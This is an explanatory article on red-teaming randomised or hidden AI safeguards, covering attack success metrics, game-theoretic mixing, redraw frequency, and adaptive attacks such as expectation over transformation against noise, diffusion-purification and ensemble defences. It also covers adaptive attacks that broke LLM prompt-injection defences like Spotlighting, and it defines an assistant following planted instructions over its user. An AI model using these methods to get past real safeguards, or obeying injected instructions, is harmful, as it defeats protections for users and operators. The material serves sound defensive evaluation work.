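# Red-teaming AI systems whose safeguards are random or hidden

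## What changes for the tester when a safeguard is random or hidden

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would. AI developers do it because a chatbot that helps a student with chemistry homework may also help someone make a poison, and because users keep finding phrasings that get around safeguards. A safeguard is any part of the system meant to block harmful use, such as a filter that checks each request, a detector that scans the model's answer, or a refusal trained into the model. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), similarly defines safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

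A user jailbreaks a model when their own input defeats its safeguards. In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in a web page or email, and an AI assistant that reads it for an innocent user follows the planted instruction instead of the user's.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that achieve their aim or the share of target requests (the harmful things the tester set out to obtain) on which at least one attempt did. If an attack works on one try in ten and the tester makes ten independent tries at each target, the success rate is 10% by attempts and about 65% by targets.

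Most testing methods assume that a safeguard responds the same way each time it sees the same input. The tester changes an input slightly, resubmits it and compares the verdicts, attributing any difference to the change in the input. A randomised safeguard undermines this comparison because its verdict on the same input can vary with a random draw. With a hidden safeguard, the tester cannot see the design, settings or current state, and may not know what to target. In either case, the tester can discard a good attack after one unlucky draw. The tester can also settle for an attack that suits one version of the safeguard and never look for one that does well against all versions, which is a worse mistake and harder to notice.

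### What the tester can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of attacks on language-model defences, use three access settings:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the numbers behind the output, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
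- Black-box with final output only: the attacker sees the finished text or the bare verdict and no numbers.

A filter's scores can show a tester whether a change to a request is helping, even while the filter still blocks it. Suppose a filter rates one request 0.97 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.91, and blocks both. A tester who sees the scores knows that the rewording helped, but a tester with one-bit feedback, who learns only whether the filter blocked each request, can't tell the two results apart.

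The American standards agency NIST (2025) defines the terms slightly differently. It reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "grey-box" for anything between that and almost no knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

Randomness complicates all of these labels, because a tester can have every line of code and every parameter and still not know what the safeguard will do next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, therefore lists randomness separately among the things a defender might reveal or withhold, and distinguishes the random values from the distribution they come from. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives its attacker full white-box access except for the state of the random number generator,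 which is a sensible reading of "white-box" for a random safeguard.

### Random, secret, or both

A tester has to decide how much to assume the adversary knows. Cryptographers have had a standard answer since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One rule was that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should be considered public knowledge.

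Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They argue that a defender may keep a small secret, but the defender should be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an adversary should not be able to extract it by querying the system. These two conditions let us distinguish three situations that people easily confuse.

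A safeguard can be random with a known distribution. For example, a filter might add fresh noise to each input, and its maker might publish how the noise is generated. The tester cannot predict the next random draw but can run thousands of draws on a private copy to estimate how often an attack will get through. Carlini and colleagues consider this consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. The draw serves as the key, and the system replaces it at every request.

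A safeguard can be fixed but secret, as when a company runs one undisclosed filter on all traffic. The tester doesn't know how the filter works, but can learn more with every query because the same filter handles them all. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme case, a defence that adds one fixed random vector to a classifier's output. An attacker who knows roughly what the output would have been without the defence can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

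A safeguard is both random and hidden when the operator picks among several undisclosed filters with undisclosed probabilities, so that each answer is one draw from an unknown mixture. This is the hardest case for a tester, though the tester may soon learn the probabilities. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment in which language models played a coin-matching game, found that an opponent could use relatively few observations of a model's choices to earn more than the opponent's equilibrium payoff. If the model's behaviour stayed stable, further observations brought the opponent closer to the best it could have done with full information.

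The distinction between randomness and secrecy matters when someone reports that attacks failed. If a filter is both random and secret, the attacks may have failed only because the testers did not know its design, and that protection would end if the design leaked. Any protection from the randomness would remain. Measuring how much remains requires testers who know the design, which is one reason Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system.

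### Attacks that stay the same and attacks that adapt

A fixed-policy attack is one the tester optimised against a single unchanging version of the safeguard or took from a ready-made list. An adaptive attack changes in response to the safeguard's design or its responses. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

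Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, choosing an attack method for each. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, Spotlighting, marks off trusted text with special delimiters so that a model will not follow planted instructions. Against Spotlighting and a similar defence, the ready-made attacks of a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search that kept revising its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time.

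Those attackers had large computing budgets by design, because the aim was to learn whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. *Obfuscated Gradients* similarly argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Randomness often lengthens the search in this way. But the argument is weaker for a deployed system whose operator limits attempts or closes accounts, because an attacker may not get ten times as many queries. Testers therefore have to take the number of attempts into account.

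### Choosing at random on purpose

Game theory has terms for describing a defender who randomises deliberately. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004), a textbook chapter, defines a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's actions. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing only its own.

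Osborne's example is Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins a dollar if the coins match, the other if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the loser always wants to switch. If one player shows heads even slightly more than half the time, the other's only best response is to always show the side that wins against heads. Play is stable only when both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, because then neither can gain by changing strategy.

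A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so it can never beat the best of those actions. So when a tester faces a mixture of safeguards with known probabilities, some single attack is always a best response, and the tester does not need to randomise. However, to find that attack, the tester has to score each candidate against the whole mixture.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if one side's gain is the other's loss and both have finitely many options. Such a game also has a definite value, which is the result each side can secure whatever the other does. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) applies the theorem to misuse of a defended language model. Finding the equilibrium is a separate problem. An equilibrium-style search improves the attacker and defender in turn, each against a mixture of the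 other's strategies so far. The best-known version is the double oracle algorithm.

### Two filters and three attacks

Suppose an operator has two filters, A and B, and the tester has three candidate attacks with these chances of success on a single attempt (the numbers are invented):

| Attack | Against A | Against B | Against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
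| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A tester who searches against filter A alone will find attack a, which succeeds with probability 0.9 against A, compared with 0.6 for c. But if the operator picks A or B by coin toss, a succeeds with probability 0.5 and c with probability 0.6. A second search, this time against B, returns b, and a tester who has only a and b will report that no known attack does better than 0.5. The true worst case is 0.6, achieved by c, which both searches miss because it is not the best attack against either filter.

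If the operator always uses A, or always uses B, an attacker who knows which one can succeed with probability 0.9. If the operator instead uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, attack a succeeds with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, attack b with probability 0.9 − 0.8*p*, and attack c with probability 0.6 regardless of *p*. Attack a does no better than c when *p* is at most 0.625, and b does no better than c when *p* is at least 0.375, so the operator's worst case is 0.6 for any *p* from 0.375 to 0.625.

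Mixing has cut the operator's worst case from 0.9 to 0.6, and it can't cut it further because c always gets 0.6. Any *p* in that range, paired with an attacker who always sends c, is an equilibrium. The tester can pick c knowing only that the mixture is near even. At *p* = 0.7, however, a is best again, with 0.66.

The same thing happens in much larger games. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, study a defender who places a limited number of sensors in a network and an attacker who picks a route through it. They compare an attacker who sees the actual placement, one who sees only the probabilities, and one who sees neither. Randomising can help the defender only while the draw stays hidden. If the attacker sees the draw first, the defender's expected result is just an average over the individual placements, and an average cannot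 beat the best of them. (In the two-filter example, an attacker who sees the draw sends a against A and b against B, and is back at 0.9.)

Lin and colleagues also found that the best route against a mixture may not be the best against any single placement in it, as with attack c. An attacker who can see the placement only has to solve an ordinary shortest-path problem, which a computer does quickly. Finding the exact best route against a mixture is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large network. A tester who searches one configuration at a time may be doing so because searching against the whole mixture would take too much computation.

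### How often the operator redraws

So far the attacker has had only one attempt. With more attempts, it matters how often the operator redraws the filter, which could be for each request, session or account. We call this the redraw frequency. As an example, suppose the attacker has two attempts against the even mixture and succeeds if either works. We assume the two attempts are independent once the filter is fixed.

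| Two attempts | Fresh draw for each request | One draw for both requests |
|---|---|---|
| c, then c | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| a, then c | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a, then b | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| a, then a | 0.75 | 0.59 |

If the filter is drawn afresh for each request, using c twice is best. Both attempts fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a then b. If the filter is drawn only once, a then b is better than c twice. Whichever filter is in place, one of the two attacks fails against it with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, so both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The order helps because a failed attempt with a raises the probability that the filter is B from 0.5 to 0.9, and b is the attack for B. Under fresh draws, that information doesn't help with the next request.

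The best attack therefore depends on how often the filter is redrawn, and a tester who gets this wrong will understate the risk. If the filter doesn't change but the tester assumes it is redrawn for each attempt, they send c twice and report 0.84 when 0.91 was achievable.

In this example, frequent redrawing helps the defender if the attacker plays well (0.84 against 0.91). *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion for an attacker who sends the same input over and over. If a classifier gets an input right with probability *p* on each fresh draw, it gets it right *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. At *p* = 0.99 and a hundred tries, that is about 37%. A classifier that draws once and keeps the result gives the same answer every time, so repetition gains the attacker nothing.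 The paper calls the effect of repetition the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

The last row of the table shows the same effect on a small scale, since repeating attack a succeeds 0.75 of the time under fresh draws and 0.59 under a single draw. Fresh draws favour an attacker who repeats one attack, and a single draw favours one who switches between several. If the operator draws once per account, an attacker who can open new accounts may be able to do both, because staying in one account keeps the filter and moving to another redraws it.

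A tester who hasn't been told how often a safeguard is redrawn can try to measure it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who submits the same probe several times, treats differing answers as a sign of randomness, and discards probes that get inconsistent answers. This requires more queries. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of a fixed filter than inconsistent answers are of a random one, because a filter drawn once per account looks fixed from inside that account. To have a chance of telling the two apart, the tester has to repeat the probe from at least one other account.

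## Image classifiers that add random noise to their inputs

Researchers first learned how to test random safeguards on image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would see no difference. In a typical test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%.

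In projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attacker changes the image in small steps along the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. After each step, the attacker reduces any pixel change that exceeds a set limit. Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

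### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put two random steps in front of an ordinary classifier. The first enlarged each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels square, and the second placed the result at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros, giving 12,528 possible arrangements. The defence reduced accuracy on unattacked images only slightly. Inception-v3, one of the four networks they tried, correctly labelled 97.3% of a set of images that it had labelled perfectly without the defence.

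They then attacked Inception-v3 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong iterative method, giving the attacker three levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker optimised against | Robust accuracy without fresh randomness | Robust accuracy of the random defence |
|---|---|---|
| The bare network | 0% | 96.9% |
| One arrangement, with the image centred | 1.1% | 97.4% |
| 21 arrangements at once | 0.6% | 62.9% |

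The attack almost always worked on the random arrangement it was optimised against, but rarely on a newly drawn one. Xie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which many small steps fit the altered pixels too closely to one arrangement. In a smaller experiment, they allowed only four arrangements, each a shift of one pixel, and optimised the attack against three of them at once. The classifier's accuracy on the attacked images was 0.8% under those three arrangements and 70.2% under the fourth.

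"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" called an attack on all 12,528 arrangements of resizing and padding "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge. In a 2017 competition, an entry that added these random steps to a network already trained on adversarial examples came second of 107.

In the defence's own evaluation, however, a crude attack that takes a single gradient step reduced robust accuracy to 32.8% in the 21-arrangement test, well below the accuracy under the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the two attacks had different limits on how much they could change the image. Still, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists one-step attacks beating iterative ones as a sign that a defence makes gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

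### Averaging over the draws

The method that broke the defence, expectation over transformation (EOT), was developed for a different problem. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to make adversarial examples that would work on physical objects, where the camera angle, lighting and sensor noise change with every photograph.

Write *t* for one random transformation, *T* for the distribution it comes from, *f* for the classifier, *x* for the altered image, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss. An attacker who tunes the image to a single draw *t*₀ maximises

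*L*(*f*(*t*₀(*x*)), *y*),

but the classifier will use some other draw. EOT maximises the average loss over all draws:

E[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)], with *t* drawn from *T*.

The attacker needs the gradient of this average. The distribution *T* doesn't depend on *x*, so (for reasonably smooth functions) the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)] = E[∇*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)].

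An attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing *k* transformations, computing an ordinary gradient through each one, and averaging the gradients. The attacker then moves the pixels one step and draws *k* new transformations for the next step.

To see why the mean helps, suppose that an image has only two pixels and that two draws of the noise give the gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). An attacker who follows either gradient mostly changes the first pixel, which helps on one draw and hurts on the other. An attacker who follows the mean, (0, 1), changes only the second pixel, which helps on both.

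This also explains why 12,528 arrangements did not stop the attack. The error of a sample mean depends on how much the gradients vary and on the number of draws, and hardly at all on how many arrangements exist. Carlini and colleagues likewise note that, even when a defence has exponentially many random states, an image that consistently fools the classifier over a moderate number of draws will often fool it on the rest.

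Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, noise and similar changes. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The turtle attack worked even though they did not know the true distribution of lighting and printing errors and optimised over an approximation. A tester who has only a rough idea of how a safeguard draws its randomness may therefore still be able to defeat it.

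*Obfuscated Gradients* then used EOT to attack the resizing defence. Robust accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, with no pixel changing by more than about 3% of its range. An attack counted only if it fooled the classifier on all ten random draws. A single altered image could therefore beat practically every arrangement, so choosing among them at random gave the defender no protection. It is as if attack c in the previous section's two-filter example had succeeded nearly every time. The 21-arrangement attack had failed to find such images because it overfitted to its 21 arrangements.

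Another defence in the same study, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's internal units. Its inventors had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each one, reduced the network's accuracy to 0% under the same pixel limit.

### Fixing the randomness first

When an attack on a random defence fails, either the randomness stopped it or the attack never worked. Carlini and colleagues give a procedure for telling these apart:

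1. Pick one random value, make the defence use it every time, and attack that version. If the attack fails here, it probably has a bug or a bad setting, and the tester should repair it before going on.
2. Bring the randomness back slowly and check that the success rate begins to fall.
3. Against the full defence, repeat each step of the attack over several draws, as in EOT.

A tester who skips the first step may credit the randomness with stopping an attack that was broken from the start.

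Testers of ordinary defences can also check their gradients by running an attack that doesn't use them. If it beats the gradient-based attack, something is wrong with the gradients. Randomness disables this check too. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that when gradient-free attacks failed, the model was most often a random one.

### An attacker who resubmits the same image

An attacker using EOT needs the classifier's internals and must be willing to do the computation. Lucas and colleagues describe a persistent attacker who keeps resubmitting the same image and needs only one-bit feedback.

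Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. Its main attraction is a certificate, which guarantees that small changes to the image cannot alter the winning label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least *p* > ½, this guarantee covers every change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.95, the radius is about 0.82. In practice the defender estimates *p* by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty.

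Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They shuffled the results into groups of *n* and took the vote in each group to estimate how often the defence would classify that image correctly. They compared this with a deterministic version that reused the same noise for every prediction. As the number of attempts grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the deterministic version's at every *n* they tried, including the original defence's *n* of 100.

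Suppose the random classifier labels a certain image correctly with probability 0.95. An attacker who submits it 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one wrong label. With fixed noise, the classifier would give the same label every time, so the attacker would succeed on only about 5% of such images, regardless of the number of attempts.

The size of this effect depends on how the errors are spread across images. If the classifier is always right on 95% of images and always wrong on the other 5%, its average accuracy is still 95%, but resubmitting an image gains nothing. Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies brings most images close to one of these two cases, where the classifier is almost always right or almost always wrong. For example, if each noisy copy is classified correctly with probability 0.95, the majority of 100 copies is almost never wrong. The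 decline that Lucas and colleagues saw at *n* = 100 must therefore come mainly from images on which the vote is almost evenly split.

The deterministic version's advantage also depends on the attacker sending exactly the same image each time. An attacker who changes a few pixels between attempts gets new chances against fixed noise too, although the outcomes of those attempts are not independent.

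Lucas and colleagues then tested whether the randomness had provided any protection by running PGD against random and deterministic versions of three defences. For smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five copies. For a defence that refines a noisy image with an energy-based model (a network that scores how natural an image looks), they were nearly identical. The result for the third defence, DiffPure, was less clear.

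### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure. It adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model (an image generator that denoises in many steps), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Lucas and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy on attacked images as 88% with its original random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, accuracy matched the original. They concluded that most of the protection came from the denoising.

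The attack failed on 67% of images with the noise held fixed, which should have prompted suspicion under the rule of fixing the randomness first. The denoising may have been strong, or the attack may have been weak. The three-pattern result is also suspicious, because an attacker who knows all three patterns can average over them.

Later work suggests that the attack was weak. Computing an exact gradient through DiffPure's dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, so early testers used approximations. Lucas and colleagues used the defence's published code and its original attack method. Another possible reason for their result is that their deterministic version kept some randomness. They fixed the initial noise, which they describe as DiffPure's only random part, but later papers treat the denoising steps as random too.

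The DiffPure paper had argued that masked gradients did not explain its robustness results, because a gradient-free attack did worse than the gradient-based one. But Carlini and colleagues had already found this check unreliable for random models.

Estimates of robustness then fell. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended PGD with EOT and full gradients. *ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients, with many more steps and draws, and recomputed intermediate results to save memory. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) used the same fixed seeds for noising and denoising in both the attack and the test.

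| Source | Attack on diffusion purification, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | Standard attack suite, estimated gradients | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with EOT, full gradients, more steps and draws | 45.83% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | PGD, fresh noise | 71.9% |
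| Yuezhang and Wei | PGD with EOT, fresh noise | 59.3% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | PGD, noise fixed and known | 23.7% |

The papers used different models and settings, so the cleanest comparison is among the last three rows. Yuezhang and Wei conclude that most of the reported robustness came from randomness interfering with the attacker's search, and that about 24% was genuine.

They also argue that EOT does not solve the problem here, because it optimises an image against the average of all noise draws, while the test uses one particular draw. In DiffPure, the draws differ greatly. By their measure, the internal noise affects the purified image about 170 times as much as the attacker's permitted changes do. Attacks tuned to two different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the best attack on a given seed to only 0.17.

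The 23.7% is the robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise in advance, like the attacker in the previous section who sees which filter the operator drew. An attacker facing a deployed defence would know only the distribution of the noise. Not being able to predict the draw is a handicap, and Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to rely on it. If the fixed-noise attack was close to the best possible, the true robust accuracy against one attempt is between 23.7% and 59.3%. Yuezhang and Wei expect that averaging over many more draws would lower the upper figure.

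The defence does much worse when the attacker gets several attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that testing the final image once understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits it. They instead count an image as safe only if the classifier is right on all *N* purifications. *N* is typically ten, on the reasoning that a login system would block the attacker after that many attempts. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, used the same measure and fixed errors they had found in earlier gradient code. They averaged over as many as 128 draws per step, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

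Wang and colleagues argue that different random draws can require conflicting changes to the image, so that the mean gradient misleads the attack. Their attack concentrates on the more vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues found that plain averaging with correct gradients worked better than this method. Their result suggests that the earlier problems with averaging came at least partly from faulty code, though it doesn't rule out conflicts between draws in other defences.

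Kassis and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote over several purified copies, which helped somewhat. They then defeated this defence with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which reduced robust accuracy to about zero.

### Testing random defences in 2026

EOT is still the standard tool, and researchers still report large drops in accuracy when they use it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. With Gaussian noise added, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who did not know about the defence. An adaptive attack that averaged over just two noise draws per step cut this to 12.1%. With JPEG compression, which involves no randomness, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% under the adaptive attack. The test used only 60 pages, too few to distinguish the two defences, so there is little sign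 that the noise gave extra protection.

Computation remains the main obstacle to testing purification defences, because every random draw requires running the whole diffusion model again. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one successful attack on a purification defence took two days on two A100 graphics processors. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left a rival defence out of its adaptive tests because each evaluation needed three diffusion passes. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) addresses the memory demands of these attacks, and warns that approximate gradients may still be inflating reported robustness. There is less evidence for text. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), as of June 2026 nobody had published an adaptive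 attack that broke either of the two main diffusion purifiers for text. This lack of published attacks is not evidence that the purifiers are strong, and the survey treats it as an open opportunity for attackers.

### Whether defenders should avoid randomness

Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenders avoid randomness whenever possible, in both deployment and evaluation, and that anyone who does use it also test a deterministic version.

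The advice about evaluation has held up well. Fixing the noise exposed how much of DiffPure's score depended on the attacker's difficulties. Some designers now start from a deterministic defence. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, describes an image purifier with no randomness at test time, and in its white-box tests, the attacker has the random number generator and its seed.

The advice about deployment is more doubtful. It rests partly on the finding that a deterministic version is about as robust as the random one, but later results contradict this for diffusion purification. Against an attacker with one attempt, the robustness of Yuezhang and Wei's system fell from 59.3% with fresh noise to 23.7% with fixed noise that the attacker knew. An operator could keep the fixed noise secret, but one leak or enough queries might reveal it, and an attacker who finds an image that works can reuse it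 every time.

Certified smoothing is another exception. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the noise voids the certificate, because the proof assumes the attacker cannot predict the noise. When an image is certified by a wide margin, the classifier also gives a large majority of its noisy copies the same label, so resubmitting the image gains the attacker little. Kassis and colleagues object that certificates cover only small changes to an image and require thousands of noisy copies of it, which is too slow for many uses.

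Most attackers of a deployed system don't have white-box access, and Lucas and colleagues note that randomness makes query-based attacks harder. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) had argued for randomness in spam filtering and intrusion detection, partly because attackers of these systems can usually only guess at the model.

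The value of fresh noise depends on what happens to an attacker after a failed attempt. At *p* = 0.95, an attacker succeeds 14% of the time if the operator blocks the account after three attempts, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spammer or phisher often faces no such limit, because the filter judges each message separately and keeps no record of earlier failures. Fresh noise is a poor choice in that setting unless the vote is large enough to make errors very rare. It may well be worth using if the attacker loses an account or alerts an investigator with each failure.

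## Classifiers drawn at random from a small set

A defender can also train several classifiers and draw one at random for each input, which researchers call a mixture of classifiers or a randomised ensemble. Between 2020 and 2022, testers who used the standard adaptive attack greatly overestimated how robust these ensembles were, even though they look easier to test than random noise. With two classifiers, for example, a tester who has both and knows the probability of drawing each can calculate an attack's exact chance of success without sampling.

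### The adversarial examples game

The defender has several classifiers and draws classifier *fᵢ* with probability *qᵢ*. The attacker knows all the classifiers and probabilities but not the draw. Given an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker picks a change *d* no larger than some limit. The payoff is the chance of a wrong label:

error = Σ *qᵢ* · 1[*fᵢ*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*],

where the bracketed term is 1 if classifier *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The attacker wants a high error rate over all the images, and the defender chooses the probabilities to keep it low. The game is zero-sum, like Matching Pennies, and the attacker gets one attempt at each image.

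The defender hopes that a change that fools one classifier will not fool the others. The method also takes less compute than a majority vote, because it runs only one classifier on each input instead of all of them.

### The argument for mixing

The best-known argument that mixing can beat any single classifier comes from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They assume two labels, an attacker who does not randomise, and a penalty on the attacker that represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. In one version, the penalty is λ, a number between 0 and 1, for every input the attacker changes.

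Such an attacker only changes inputs close enough to the classifier's decision boundary to cross it. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip of input space that the attacker has emptied, but then the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that one side can always do better by changing its strategy, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

The defender then adds a second classifier, chosen as the best response to the optimal attack on the first. An attack that fools the first classifier fails on the second. If the defender draws the first with probability *q*, this attack earns *q* − λ, compared with 1 − λ when the first classifier was used alone. An attack that fools only the second classifier earns 1 − *q* − λ. The theorem requires *q* to be greater than both λ and 1 − λ, so this last payoff is negative and the attacker does not attempt that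 attack.

The proof therefore depends heavily on penalizing the attacker for changes. Without that penalty, λ is zero and no mixture satisfies the condition.

Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method. They trained one network on adversarial examples in the usual way, trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first, and drew the second 20% of the time. Under PGD with the exact average loss, this mixture had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for the first network alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, the mixture had 40% accuracy, compared with 26%. The theorem did not cover these tests because the PGD attacker faced no penalty for changing an image.

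Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let both sides randomise. In their example, the inputs are positions on a line. Half the data is at position 0 and has the label −1. The other half has the label +1 and is split evenly between positions −1 and +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½.

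Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make every answer wrong. Against an even mixture, the attacker can still fool both classifiers on the outer points by moving them to 0, where both answer −1. But moving a central point from 0 to the left fools only the first classifier, and moving it to the right fools only the second, so half of the attacks on central points fail and the error rate falls from 1 to ¾. If the attacker always moved the central points to the right, the defender could reduce the error rate to ½ by using only the first classifier. If the attacker tosses a coin for each central point, the defender gains nothing by switching, so the two mixed strategies are an equilibrium.

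Meunier and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria, as close to exact as one likes, exist under mild conditions. The loss must be bounded, non-negative and measurable, and its value at any input must be at least as high as the values it approaches nearby. The error rate of a neural network with continuous activation functions meets these conditions. If the defender has a finite set of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

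Meunier and colleagues describe finding the best attack on a given mixture as usually NP-hard, and the theorem does not help a tester do it. In their experiments, they used versions of PGD adapted to mixtures and measured a gain of a little over one percentage point compared with a single network.

### When the average gradient fools neither classifier

These tests used expectation over transformation, the standard recommendation for random defences, and could compute the expectation exactly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed why the resulting attack can still fail.

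Suppose two classifiers answer "cat" when their score is positive. An attacker changes the values of two pixels in a picture of a cat by *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the scores become

- first classifier: 1 + *d*₁ + 0.1*d*₂
- second classifier: 1 − *d*₁ + 0.1*d*₂

The defender draws each classifier half of the time, and the attacker can make a change of total (Euclidean) length 2.

For linear classifiers like these, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the individual gradients. Each classifier's weight is the probability of drawing it times the probability it gives to the wrong label. The two weights are equal at the start. Changing the first pixel moves the two classifiers' scores in opposite directions, so its contributions cancel and only the small effect of the second pixel remains. The attack lowers the second pixel as far as it can, to *d*₂ = −2. Both scores are then 0.8, and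 both classifiers still output "cat".

If the attacker instead lowers the first pixel by 2, the scores are −1 and 3. The first classifier is wrong, so the attack succeeds half the time. No allowed change fools both classifiers, so this is the best possible result, and the averaged attack missed it.

In this example, starting from a random point would usually break the tie and let the attack succeed. But sometimes the objective is wrong. Suppose the scores are 1 − *d*₁ and 1 − *d*₂ and the limit is 1.2. Splitting the change equally gives two scores of about 0.15 and fools neither classifier. Applying it all to the first pixel gives scores of −0.2 and 1, which fools one. The average loss (the usual logarithmic one) is 0.62 for the equal split and 0.56 for the single-pixel change, so even a perfect search for the highest average loss would choose the equal split.

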